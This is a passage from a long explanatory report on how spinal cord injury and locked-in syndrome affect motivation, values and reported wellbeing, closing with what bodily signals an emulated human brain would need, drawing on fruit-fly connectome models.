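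Several known factors that don't involve emotion contribute to tiredness after a cord injury. Besides unstable blood pressure, Moro and colleagues link poor attention to low oxygen during sleep, which is a particular problem after neck injuries. In a small study, warming people with neck injuries for up to two hours improved their attention, working memory and speed, but had no such effect on uninjured people. The review found no research on how drugs for muscle spasm affect thinking in people with spinal cord injuries, though some of these drugs cause drowsiness. Fatigue may also affect people with locked-in syndrome, since patients in one study had difficulty only towards the end of the tests.

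The causes of reduced motivation predict different patterns, so researchers could separate them.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Lost bodily feedback | Greater loss after higher and more complete injuries, even in people without pain or low mood |
| Pain | Loss that follows the severity of pain more than the level of injury, and eases with pain relief |
| Depression | Loss of interest in most things, including those that the injury leaves untouched |
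| Drugs | Loss that begins or changes with the dose |
| Lost opportunity | Continued wanting, with activity returning when the person has privacy, transport, a partner or a good carer |

Moro and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gustin and colleagues as evidence that the brain's reorganisation after spinal cord injury reaches regions involved in emotion and motivation. The study used MRI to measure how water moves through brain tissue in 23 people with complete chest-level injuries, 12 with nerve pain below the injury and 11 with no pain. Differences in the nucleus accumbens, a centre of the reward system, and in the orbitofrontal cortex were associated with the pain. All 23 people had lost sensation below the chest, so lost feedback alone can't explain these differences. The study measured tissue, so it can't establish that anyone wanted things less.

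### Goals, relationships and character

Very little of this evidence concerns values. To find out whether an injury changes them, researchers would need to know what people cared about beforehand. Because these injuries are unexpected, researchers usually ask afterwards. In interviews published in 2008, Chun and Lee found that people with spinal cord injuries spoke of closer family relationships, meaningful activities and a new appreciation of life. Such accounts deserve attention, but people who feel they have grown may be more willing to be interviewed, and people's present priorities affect how they remember their earlier ones. This is part of the problem of response shift.

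People can change their goals after a spinal cord injury without changing their values. A climber who takes up wheelchair rugby may still be pursuing risk, skill and company. Changes in relationships are just as hard to interpret. American studies have found that marriages are more likely to end in the first few years after an injury, but a divorce doesn't show who wanted it or whether either person's idea of a good marriage had changed.

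In 1998 Daniel Rohe and James Krause reported that the occupational interests of men with spinal cord injuries were largely stable over 11 years. However, they first tested the men after the injury, so the study could not show whether the men's interests had changed when they were injured.

Surveys that follow the same people for years could detect a change after spinal cord injury, but the injury is too rare. In the United States about 54 people per million suffer one each year, so a survey that followed 20,000 people for a decade would include about 11 new injuries, only some of them in the neck. Military records may be more promising. Finland's army has given conscripts a personality test since 1982, and researchers could look for men who later injured their spinal cords and test them again.

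No study in Moro and colleagues' tables measured moral judgement, personal goals or personality before and after an injury, and there seems to be none elsewhere. The review's search covered cognition and emotion, so it could have missed research on personality that used other terms. The best indirect evidence against a change of character is that doctors have treated very large numbers of people with high spinal injuries and have not described a change like E.V.R.'s as typical. They could miss a subtle change, especially when a patient's whole way of life has changed at once. Questionnaires might miss it too, since E.V.R. gave normal answers to ethical dilemmas, so researchers would also have to ask families and friends how the person behaves.

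## Reported wellbeing in locked-in syndrome

People with classic locked-in syndrome still receive most of the signals from their bodies but can respond only with their eyes. When researchers asked patients about their lives, most of those who replied rated them as fairly good, whereas healthy people tend to imagine such a life as one of the worst possible. How much these ratings reveal about patients' feelings depends on what the researchers asked, who was able to answer, and whether the patients' idea of a good life had changed since they fell ill.

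Evaluative wellbeing is how a person judges their life as a whole, and experienced wellbeing is how they feel from moment to moment. Graham and Naci (2021), in *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, take this distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jason Riis, and describe an experiment in which the two differed. Volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15°C. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain, because people judge a remembered experience largely by its worst moment and its end. Judging a whole life also relies on memory. A locked-in man could therefore truthfully call his life good while being anxious for much of the day, or judge it poor while enjoying most of his days.

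### A scale built from the patient's memories

The largest surveys used the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA; "anamnestic" means based on memory). Patients recall the best period of their life before the illness, scored +5, and the worst period of their whole life, scored −5, then rate their present life between the two. The answer is a single number, which patients can give by blinking. Comparing their present life with their own past also discourages them from answering that they are doing well for someone so disabled.

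The difficulty is that locked-in syndrome can change the scale. Suppose that a woman's wellbeing could be measured directly from 0 to 10. Her best years were at 9, her worst time before the stroke was a divorce at 4, and her life now is at 5. The ACSA score is:

score = 10 × (present − worst) ÷ (best − worst) − 5

If the divorce is her worst memory, she scores −3. But perhaps her first weeks after the stroke, when nobody had noticed that she was conscious, were at 0. Those weeks are then her worst memory, and the same present life scores +0.6. The stroke has moved her score from clearly unhappy to slightly happy by giving her something worse to compare with. If she also idealises her best years and remembers them as a 10, her score falls from +0.6 to 0.

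### The French surveys

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome in January 2008. Ninety-one replied. The researchers excluded 21 who gave no ACSA rating and five who left out answers about how far they had returned to normal life. The remaining 65 had been locked in for between 1 and 28 years, with a median of 8.

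Forty-seven of the 65 patients (72 percent) rated their lives at 0 or above, and the researchers called them happy. These patients had a median score of +3 and the other 18 had a median of −4, so the patients fell into two distinct groups. Counting 0 as happy is generous, since 0 is the midpoint between the best and worst times of a person's life. Many of the 65 also no longer had classic locked-in syndrome, as 55 percent had recovered some speech and 70 percent some limb movement.

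The researchers thought that those who didn't return the questionnaire might have the lowest quality of life. The table shows how the result would change if the 103 people missing from the analysis were less happy than the 65 in it.

| Happy people among the 103 missing | Happy people among all 168 | Share of all 168 |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (the same share as in the survey) | 121 | 72% |
| 52 (half) | 99 | 59% |
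| 37 (just over a third) | 84 | 50% |
| 26 (a quarter) | 73 | 43% |
| None | 47 | 28% |

Happy members would no longer be a majority if fewer than about 36 percent of the missing people were happy. That is possible, but the missing people would have to be at most about half as likely to be happy as those included. The 26 people whom the researchers excluded were less educated and in more pain than the rest, which is some evidence that the missing people were less happy. Even if all 26 were unhappy, 47 of the 91 who replied would still be happy, just over half. The safest conclusion is that a large minority of the association's members, and probably a majority, rated their lives as at least middling.

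Fifty-eight percent of the respondents did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Only half of the happy group wanted resuscitation, compared with 14 percent of the unhappy group. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the statements of happiness harder to interpret. But a person can value their present life and still refuse resuscitation because they don't want to risk surviving a cardiac arrest with further brain damage. Of the 59 people who answered the question on euthanasia, 4 (7 percent) wanted it at the time, though it was illegal in France and some may have seen no point in asking for it.

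In the survey, 54 percent of patients reported moderate anxiety and 13 percent extreme anxiety, according to *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023). If all 65 patients answered that question, at least 25 must have been both happy on the ACSA and anxious. Evaluative and experienced wellbeing seem to have differed in these patients, and the headline figure of 72 percent describes only evaluative wellbeing.

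For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) sent a questionnaire to 197 people in 2007 and received 67 replies. They wrote to those 67 again in 2013, and 39 answered. The researchers report that 70 percent had a stable or improved quality of life, but this figure covers only the 30 people who gave an ACSA rating both times. Eleven of them had improved, ten had stayed the same and nine had got worse, so it is also true that 63 percent were stable or worse. The study suggests that, on average, wellbeing neither falls sharply nor keeps rising once a person has been locked in for years.

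Eleven of the 39 patients had since developed chronic pain or come to need a feeding tube, a breathing tube or a urinary catheter. Their average ACSA score was 0.8, against 1.6 for the others. The difference was far from statistically significant, but a comparison of groups this small would detect only a large effect.

Rousseau's team recruited through the same French association as Bruno's, only a few months earlier, so the two surveys probably include many of the same people and can't count as independent confirmation. In Rousseau's survey, 67 percent of patients were in favour of resuscitation in 2007, compared with 42 percent in Bruno's. Different wording or different respondents might explain the gap. Some patients also changed their minds. Only 15 of the 23 who had wanted resuscitation in 2007 still wanted it in 2013, and the one person in this group who had wanted euthanasia in 2007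 no longer did.

### Patients with motor neuron disease

Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, visited 19 people in Poland who were locked in by motor neuron disease. The disease damages the brain as well as the nerves to the muscles, so these patients are poor evidence about bodily signals, but the researchers questioned them more thoroughly than anyone had questioned the French patients. Each interview took three or four hours, with breaks. Most patients answered by looking at letters or numbers on an eye-tracking screen, where they could see and correct what they had typed. The others answered mainly by blinking.

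On the ACSA, 11 patients scored above 0 and eight below, with a median of +1. About a quarter had clinically significant depression, and almost half had a milder low mood. These results are less positive than the paper's conclusion that patients can maintain a high sense of wellbeing, though they support the claim that some do. The five patients with no physical function left, on a scale that measures speech, swallowing, movement and breathing, all rated their lives positively and were not clinically depressed. They could still use their eyes, which they needed to answer the questions.

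All 17 patients on invasive ventilation, in which a machine pumps air through a tube in the windpipe, said they would choose it again. For 12 of them it had begun in an emergency, and seven of those 12 had received no information about it beforehand. Their answers show that people can come to accept a treatment they never asked for. But Polish law gave them no way to stop it, and people who can't stop a treatment have a strong motive to accept it.

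The researchers also asked the carers, most of them spouses or other close relatives, to guess the patients' answers. The carers guessed that the patients were more depressed than the patients reported. They also guessed lower ACSA scores, but this difference was not statistically significant. The paper's summary nevertheless says that carers significantly underestimated wellbeing.

*Life can be worth living in locked-in syndrome* (Lulé and colleagues, 2009) had already reviewed the evidence on patients locked in by strokes and by motor neuron disease, and added new data. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues cite it as evidence that patients with other diagnoses and strong social support can adapt as well. The two papers aren't fully independent, because Dorothée Lulé worked on both, and Bruno and several of her colleagues also worked on the 2009 one. A few research groups and patient associations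 produced much of what is known about wellbeing in locked-in syndrome.

### What the 2023 review adds

Yoshiki and colleagues found 13 studies from eight countries and concluded that patients generally had reasonable psychological wellbeing, or about the same as the general population's. They called a result "reasonable" if it was similar to or better than a scale's reference score. The ACSA's reference score is 0, so a group that rated its life as halfway between the best and worst times its members remembered would count as having reasonable wellbeing.

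Two of the review's figures are misleading. It reports that between 27 and 68 percent of patients had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia, but the 68 percent in its own table is the share of Bruno's patients who never thought of suicide. It also reports that anxiety and mood disorders fell from 55 to 31 percent over the six years of Rousseau's study. The 31 percent were patients who newly developed such a disorder in that time, so the figure is not evidence of improvement.

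The review is most useful for showing how much the result depends on the questionnaire. In *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019), four people completed a scale that asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Three scored below zero, which the scale defines as a state worse than death. Researchers usually calculate such scores from the general public's opinions about how bad it would be to live with each problem. The scores therefore reflect how healthy people imagine being unable to move, and are weak evidence of how these three people felt. Depression questionnaires that count tiredness as a symptom cause a similar problem.

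One of the 13 studies used a measure closer to experienced wellbeing. In 2017 Katharina Linse's group in Germany asked 11 people locked in by motor neuron disease how often they had recently felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days had held things that interested them. Their average score was 63.6 out of 100, slightly above the reference score of 60 that Yoshiki and colleagues give. The result is encouraging, but ten of the 11 lived at home with round-the-clock nursing. None of the 13 studies tracked patients' feelings through ordinary days, as Poerio's team did by texting healthy volunteers.

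In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* (2022), 25 of 51 patients reported pain, which affected their sleep and thinking. Most of these 25 didn't tell the clinical staff about it. Eighteen received some treatment and rated its effect as moderate.

### Who answers, and through whom

To be included in these surveys, patients have to survive, join an association, have someone to help them and choose to reply, and happier people may be more likely to meet each of these conditions. Rousseau and colleagues cite a death rate of 87 percent in the first four months after a stroke that causes locked-in syndrome, from a 1986 review. Many people with motor neuron disease decline a ventilator and die before they are locked in. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz's team emailed the carers of 103 patients and heard from 25, and every patient they interviewed had a carer at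 home.

Survivorship bias could also make it look as if people adapt when they don't. In Bruno's survey, people who had been locked in for longer were happier, but the researchers point out that unhappy patients might die sooner because they develop more complications, receive less vigorous treatment or decide to stop it. Rousseau's results make this explanation less likely for people who have survived the first years, since they record only two deaths between 2007 and 2013. But the team lost touch with 28 of the original 67 patients, and it isn't clear how thoroughly anyone checked what had happened to them.

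Most patients need another person to record their answers. A carer might read out the numbers from −5 to +5 and wait for a blink, and could easily stop at the number they expect. Patients may also not want to tell the spouse who looks after them that life is miserable. Bruno's team advised helpers in writing not to influence the replies, but couldn't check whether they followed this advice. Rousseau's team didn't record whether the patient or the carer had filled in the form.

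These biases don't all make patients seem happier. If carers had answered for the patients, the scores would probably have been too low, judging by the Polish carers' guesses. *Demographic and Clinical Correlates of Quality of Life Domains*, a 2026 study of people with spinal cord injuries, found that more than half needed a professional's help with the questionnaire, and that they reported a worse physical and social quality of life than those who filled it in alone. This difference may not come from the help, because people who need help are usually more disabled. The best check is to compare surveys that used a helper with interviews in which patients typed with their eyes. The Polish patients, most of whom could type this way, had a median ACSA score of +1, and Rousseau's patients had a median of +1.5 in 2007. The diseases and countries differed, but this comparison shows no sign that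 helpers greatly inflated the French scores.

The means of communication also seems to affect wellbeing. Among Rousseau's patients in 2013, those who relied on a yes-no code had a median score of 2, compared with 3 for the others. This is weak evidence, because the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for suicidal thoughts. An effect is still plausible, since a person who can only answer yes or no can't start a conversation or change its subject.

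### Adaptation and the three forms of response shift

Many severely disabled people report a good quality of life, which surprises outsiders so regularly that researchers call it the disability paradox. This is partly because healthy people who imagine a disability think mainly about what it would take away, and underestimate how well they would adapt (Graham 2021, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*). Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* (2022) quotes the neurologist Steven Laureys, who worked on Bruno's survey, warning people not to project their own thoughts and feelings onto patients.

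The rest of the explanation concerns the patients. They can adapt in practical ways, such as learning to use a computer with their eyes, which actually improves their lives. Their reported wellbeing can also rise because they have changed how they judge their lives, which researchers call response shift. Response shift takes three forms.

Recalibration is a change in what the points on a scale mean to a person. After months without any means of communication, someone might rate a day with one good conversation as an 8 when they would once have rated it a 4. Reprioritisation is a change in how much different parts of life matter to the person. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person thinks a good life is. For example, someone who once thought it meant success may now think it means being close to other people.

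Recalibration makes comparisons over time misleading without necessarily changing anything else about the person. Reprioritisation changes how much each part of life matters to them. The invented figures below are for a man who rates each part of his life out of 10 after a stroke. His overall rating is the average of these ratings, weighted by how important each part is to him.

| Part of life | His satisfaction now | Weight by his old priorities | Weight by his new priorities |
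|---|---|---|---|
| Sport and travel | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Work | 2 | 30% | 10% |
| Family and friends | 8 | 20% | 50% |
| Music, books and ideas | 8 | 10% | 30% |
| **Overall rating** | | **3.4** | **6.7** |

His life is poor judged by what he cared about before the stroke, but fairly good judged by what he cares about now. He hasn't made a mistake in either case, and his circumstances are the same in both columns. The improvement comes entirely from the weights, which represent what he cares about. If values are what a person cares about and would choose on reflection, a lasting reordering that he endorses is a change of values. A survey showing that he is content therefore doesn't show that he has kept his earlier values.

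However, the man may have stopped thinking about sport only because it is out of reach, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't get are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called such changes adaptive preferences. One way to tell whether the man's values have changed, or whether he has only set the old ones aside, would be to ask if he would still put his family first after recovering. None of the surveys asked this.

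Bruno and colleagues describe adaptation in much the same terms. They suggest that happy patients may have managed to reorder their needs and values, while unhappy ones "cannot shed the needs and values from their previous life". Their data don't test this hypothesis, because they asked each person only once. Rousseau's team asked twice, but the patients had already been locked in for about seven years the first time, and most of the adaptation had probably happened by then.

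The questionnaires differ in how much they reflect changes in patients' priorities. Besides the ACSA, the Polish patients completed a scale on which they named the five areas of life that mattered most to them, gave each a weight and rated their satisfaction with it. On that scale 17 of the 19 scored above the midpoint, whereas only 11 scored above 0 on the ACSA. The midpoints may not be equivalent, but a difference in this direction would be expected if patients had shifted their priorities towards things they could still have, since the ACSA has them compare their present wellbeing with memories from before the disease.

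In 2012 Marie-Christine Nizzi and colleagues asked more directly whether locked-in patients feel that they are still themselves. Forty-four French patients and 20 healthy medical professionals answered 15 questions about identity, the body and meaning in life. The patients who felt most like their old selves tended to answer more positively about their bodies and about meaning. The researchers concluded that the paralysed body remains important to patients' sense of who they are, and that the professionals predicted patients' experience poorly. The study can't show that anyone's character or values stayed the same, because it relied on patients' memories of how they used to be. People can also feel entirely like themselves after what they care about has changed, as most do between the ages of 20 and 50.

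### Comparison with spinal cord injury

The best-known study of happiness after paralysis is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large lottery prizes, 22 of their neighbours and 29 people recently paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed people rated their present happiness at 2.96 and the neighbours at 3.82. These figures don't support the conclusion writers often draw from the study, that people return to their old level of happiness whatever happens to them.

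The paralysed people rated everyday pleasures, such as talking with a friend or hearing a joke, at 3.48, much closer to the neighbours' 3.82. Their everyday experience may have been better than their overall judgement of their lives, the reverse of the pattern in Bruno's patients who were anxious but reported being happy. They also rated their past happiness at 4.41, far above the neighbours' 3.32. Bruno and colleagues call this a nostalgia effect and note that, if locked-in patients also idealise their past, the ACSA will make their present lives look worse than they are.

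Brickman's team interviewed people only after their accidents, so they couldn't measure how wellbeing had changed. Panel surveys can measure change because the same people answer them every year. In 2007 Richard Lucas used German and British panels to study people who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, with the largest falls among the most severely disabled, and recovered little over the following years. In 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed the British data differently and found that people regained about half the loss after moderate disability and about a third after severe disability.

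These panels covered every kind of disability, and probably very few participants had a spinal cord injury. Some had illnesses that kept getting worse, which would hide any adaptation. Even so, the panels are the strongest evidence against complete adaptation. Locked-in patients' median scores, between +1 and +3, are compatible with a large and lasting loss, since +5 represents the best time of their lives and nobody knows what the same patients would have scored the year before they became locked in.

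Marcel Dijkers's 1997 analysis of many studies of spinal cord injury found that people with injuries reported lower wellbeing on average than other people. Wellbeing was only weakly related to the severity of the injury, and more closely related to how far people could take part in work, family and social life. If the loss of bodily signals caused the lower wellbeing, severity should matter more. In Bruno's survey of locked-in patients, unhappiness was also associated with dissatisfaction with getting around and with leisure. Having a partner made no detectable difference to these patients' wellbeing, though it did in earlier studies of people with cord injuries.

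Wellbeing in locked-in syndrome and spinal cord injury is hard to compare because the questionnaires differ. According to *The Quality of Life in Patients with Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2024 review, the Satisfaction With Life Scale covers only people's judgements of their lives, not their feelings. In both conditions, researchers know much more about how people assess their lives than about how they feel from day to day.

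### Whether locked-in patients are unusually calm

In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Antonio Damasio proposed a different reason why locked-in patients report less misery than outsiders expect. He remarked that these patients don't seem to feel the terror their situation should cause, and suggested that the paralysis itself protects them. In his theory, a strong emotion normally runs through a "body loop", in which the brain changes the state of the body and then senses the change. If the stroke has cut off most of the brain's commands to the body, the body can't become agitated, the brain has less agitation to sense, and the patient is calmer.

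The anatomy supports only part of this idea, because the brain probably keeps most of its control over the heart, blood vessels and gut. Some patients also keep some facial expression. *Disembodied Mind* (2016) lists pathological laughing and crying among the problems that doctors have described in locked-in syndrome. The nerve fibres for spontaneous expression run separately from those for deliberate movement, so a patient who can't smile on request may still laugh or weep, sometimes without feeling amused or sad.

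The reports of anxiety are a more direct problem for Damasio's suggestion. Two-thirds of Bruno's patients said they were anxious, and 55 percent of Rousseau's had anxiety or a mood disorder in 2007. Damasio could answer that people without the syndrome would be far more anxious in their position. Testing that would require comparing them with people who are just as dependent but can move their faces, such as people on ventilators after an injury at the top of the neck, and nobody seems to have done so.

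Two results on timing fit adaptation better than the idea that paralysis causes the calm. If paralysis causes it, patients should be calm from the first days and stay that way, whereas if they adapt, they should start out distressed and improve. In an Italian study of 15 patients, which Yoshiki and colleagues describe, anxiety was mild to moderate when first measured about a month after the stroke, with an average score of 21. Three months later it had fallen to 16, which is close to normal. The patients were learning to use a communication aid at the time, and there was no comparison group, so either the aid or natural recovery could explain the change. In Bruno's survey, people who had been locked in for less time were also less happy.

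Recovery of speech points the same way. Patients who can speak again regain some of the body loop, through the breath, throat and face, so if Damasio is right they should lose some of the protection. In Bruno's survey, however, these patients were more likely to be happy. This doesn't refute Damasio's idea, because being able to talk may improve wellbeing more than any loss of calm reduces it, but it suggests that the effect he describes is small at most.

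In *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome* (2010), Pistoia, Conson and colleagues asked patients whose faces were completely paralysed to recognise emotions in other people's faces and to rate their own reactions to emotional scenes. The patients had particular difficulty recognising negative expressions. The researchers concluded that people identify an expression partly by simulating it with the brain systems that move their own face. The patients' ratings of the scenes were not impaired, although they should have been low if their feelings had been blunted as Damasio's account predicts.

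Even the recognition problem may have a cause other than the loss of facial movement. People with Moebius syndrome are born with paralysed faces, so they should all find it hard to recognise expressions if this depended on moving the face. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* tested 11 of them on five difficult tasks. Three had no difficulty on any task, and the other eight did worse on at least one than the controls, who were young and highly educated. *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* found problems recognising expressions in five of six people. Five of the six also had trouble recognising people, objects or simpler visual features, which suggests a wider problem with vision. The same paper cites a study of 37 people with the syndrome that found no impairment in recognising expressions.

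People who have never moved their faces may have learned another way to read expressions, which a stroke patient has had no time to do. But a stroke can also affect the rest of the brain. *Disembodied Mind* proposes that locked-in patients gradually develop changes in the cortex, and reports that their resting brain rhythms are less well synchronised than normal. If so, any slight change in a patient's emotions could come from these brain changes rather than the missing movement. Similarly, a patient's calmness could come from a sedative or an antidepressant. Observers may also think a patient is calm because the patient's face can't show distress.

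### People who can no longer move their eyes

All the patients in these surveys could communicate. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz's team had to leave out two people because they couldn't communicate with them. Patients in the completely locked-in state, which usually comes late in motor neuron disease, have lost even their eye movements, and almost nothing is known about their wellbeing.

Some researchers have feared that people in this state would lose motivation. Niels Birbaumer, a neuroscientist in Tübingen who worked for decades on communication with paralysed people, suggested that goal-directed thinking might fade when it no longer affects the world. Perhaps a person stops wanting things when their wishes have no effect, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

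In 2017 Birbaumer, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes-or-no questions by thinking the answer while sensors on the scalp measured blood oxygen in the brain. When the correct answer was known, the patients' answers were right about 70 percent of the time. The patients had apparently also said that they were happy, and newspapers around the world repeated this. Another Tübingen researcher, Martin Spüler, reanalysed the data and couldn't reproduce the result. In 2019 the German Research Foundation, which had funded some of the work, found that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct, in part by recording and analysing the data incompletely. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper that year. The two researchers stood by their findings, but the study is not reliable evidence that these patients are content.

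Brain scans have let some other people who can't move answer questions. Graham describes a man whom doctors had considered vegetative for 12 years. He answered by imagining one of two activities in a scanner, because each produces a different pattern of brain activity. He correctly gave his own name and that of a carer he had met only after his accident, and he indicated that he enjoyed watching hockey on television and wasn't in pain. He had a severe brain injury, not locked-in syndrome, and a few yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell whether he thought his life was good. But they do show that he still had preferences after years of being unable to express any.

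In 2022 Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues published a new case in *Nature Communications*. Surgeons had placed two small grids of electrodes in the motor cortex of a 34-year-old man with motor neuron disease, who could no longer use his eyes reliably enough to communicate. Attempts to decode imagined movements failed for about three months. Then the team played him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the activity of the recorded brain cells, and he learned to raise the pitch for yes and lower it for no. He used these answers to choose letters, at about one a minute, and produced intelligible messages on 44 of the 107 days he tried to spell.

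He asked for particular soups through his feeding tube, for loud music and for his head to be raised when visitors came, and he invited his small son to watch a film with him. These wishes count against the idea that goal-directed thought must die out once a person can't act on it. The electrodes record individual cells, a far more direct signal than blood oxygen measured through the skull, and whole sentences are harder to produce by chance than a yes or a no. But this was a single case, he had been out of contact for months rather than many years, and two of the researchers had written the earlier paper that was retracted. He also used his messages to tell his family and carers what he wanted that day, and he did not rate his life.

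## What an emulated brain could be given in place of a body

Even a person in the completely locked-in state has a living body, which supplies the brain with oxygen, hormones and the signals of a beating heart. An emulated brain would have none of these unless engineers provided them. The substitutes they would need depend on how much of the nervous system they copy and how much of the body they can model.

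### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the plan that most later work refers to, which is to scan one particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it, so that it behaves essentially as the original brain did. A simulation only has to match a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also has to match the internal processes that cause them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

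Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and only some parts of the body. Their design links three programs. One runs the brain, one simulates the body by turning the brain's commands into movement and sending back sensory signals, and one models the surroundings. A robot could replace the simulated body. They call a body "adequate" if it gives the brain enough of the right information to function, and "convincing" if it feels almost the same as the original. They think an emulation could run briefly with very little body, but that over longer periods a human mind would need a body and contact with others, because sensory or motor deprivation seems to impair thinking and perception within days.

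The brain also depends on the body's chemistry, including nutrients, hormones, salt and dissolved gases. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so modelling them would take little computing power compared with modelling neurons. They think it only "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need such a model. Finding out what each compound does to the brain would be harder than running the model.

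### Worms, mice and flies

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated the whole brain of any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten features, and none did well on all of them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, joined a model of those neurons to a simulated body, but signals ran only from the neurons to the body. A newer model, BAAIWorm, adds sensory feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl.

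The worm's wiring diagram also leaves out much of how its neurons communicate. Researchers have identified 461 pairings between its neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) and the receptors that detect them. When researchers activated neurons one at a time and recorded the others, the signals often didn't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. They have also mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain, but have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring.

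The fruit fly is the most advanced case because researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, of both its brain and its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, the company's chief executive seemingly confirmed on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

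Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company's fly model covered about 140,000 neurons in the brain and no nerve cord. The team used a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the cord, as controls, two for steering and one for forward speed. Software already trained to imitate walking flies turned these commands into steps. The simulated eyes had little influence on what the fly did, and hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing. The company says its results don't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour.

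*The digital sphinx*, a paper from the University of Washington, shows that a convincing walk can prove little. The researchers connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body through an artificial network and trained that network until the fly walked. One reviewer replied that the worm's circuits also generate rhythms, so the result may not be entirely meaningless. Another wanted the researchers to try a randomly wired brain in place of the worm's, which would have been a better test of how much the wiring contributed.

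Two later models include the nerve cord and leave its wiring untrained. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly inside a virtual body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas, compared with 18 percent when they shuffled the connections. This seemed to show that the real wiring could guide the fly to food.

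In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this model and traced its navigation to a rule that Minnick's team had written by hand. The rule compared the odour on the fly's two sides and turned the body, while the brain supplied a single number that set the direction and strength of the turn. With the rule switched off, the rebuilt fly found no more food than a random walker. With the number fixed at a suitable value, flies with shuffled or damaged brains did about as well as intact ones. Minnick and colleagues had written that their tests didn't show that the wiring computed the turn. The rebuilt fly found less food than the original, so the copy wasn't exact, but the two teams agree on what the rule did.

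Muñoz Arias's own models used the connectomes of a female and a male fly. The wiring extended the mouthparts in response to sugar and stiffened a leg when something pushed it. But it couldn't hold the body upright or coordinate six legs, so he added an engineered walking controller that took commands from the brain. Neither his models nor Minnick's included internal organs or neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. The models therefore connect a nervous system to limbs and senses, but cover little of the part of the body that matters most for emotion.

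### Where the brain model ends

The makers of a human emulation would have to choose which neurons to copy and which to replace with a simpler model. The more they left out, the more signals they would have to imitate. If they copied only the cortex, they would have to imitate everything that reaches it from the brainstem, including the processed signals from the heart and gut. If they copied the brain down to the base of the skull, they would keep the brainstem's reflexes but leave out the spinal cord, including the neurons that carry sympathetic commands to the heart and blood vessels.

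Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would probably need a spinal cord. The cord has about 13.5 million neurons, far fewer than the brain, so copying it would add little work. They also suggest attaching a generic cord instead of a copy of the person's own. The emulation might then need months of subjective time to adapt, and would be essentially paralysed until it did. They don't expect this to threaten the person's identity, because people with spinal injuries don't lose theirs. However, those people still have a vagus nerve and a living body, which the emulation would have only if somebody had modelled them.

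Suppose the model ends at the base of the skull. These are the main variables that would have to cross the boundary.

| Route | Into the brain | Out of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Touch, pain, temperature, limb position, some organ signals | Commands to limbs and trunk, all sympathetic commands, commands to bladder and sexual organs |
| Vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves | Blood pressure, blood gases, stretch of the lungs and stomach, chemical signals from the gut | Commands that slow the heart, move the gut and control the throat |
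| Other cranial nerves | Sight, hearing, smell, taste, balance, sensation from the face | Commands to the eyes, face, jaw and tongue, tears and saliva |
| Blood | Oxygen, carbon dioxide, sugar, salt, temperature, hormones, immune messengers, drugs | Hormones from the pituitary gland and the hypothalamus |

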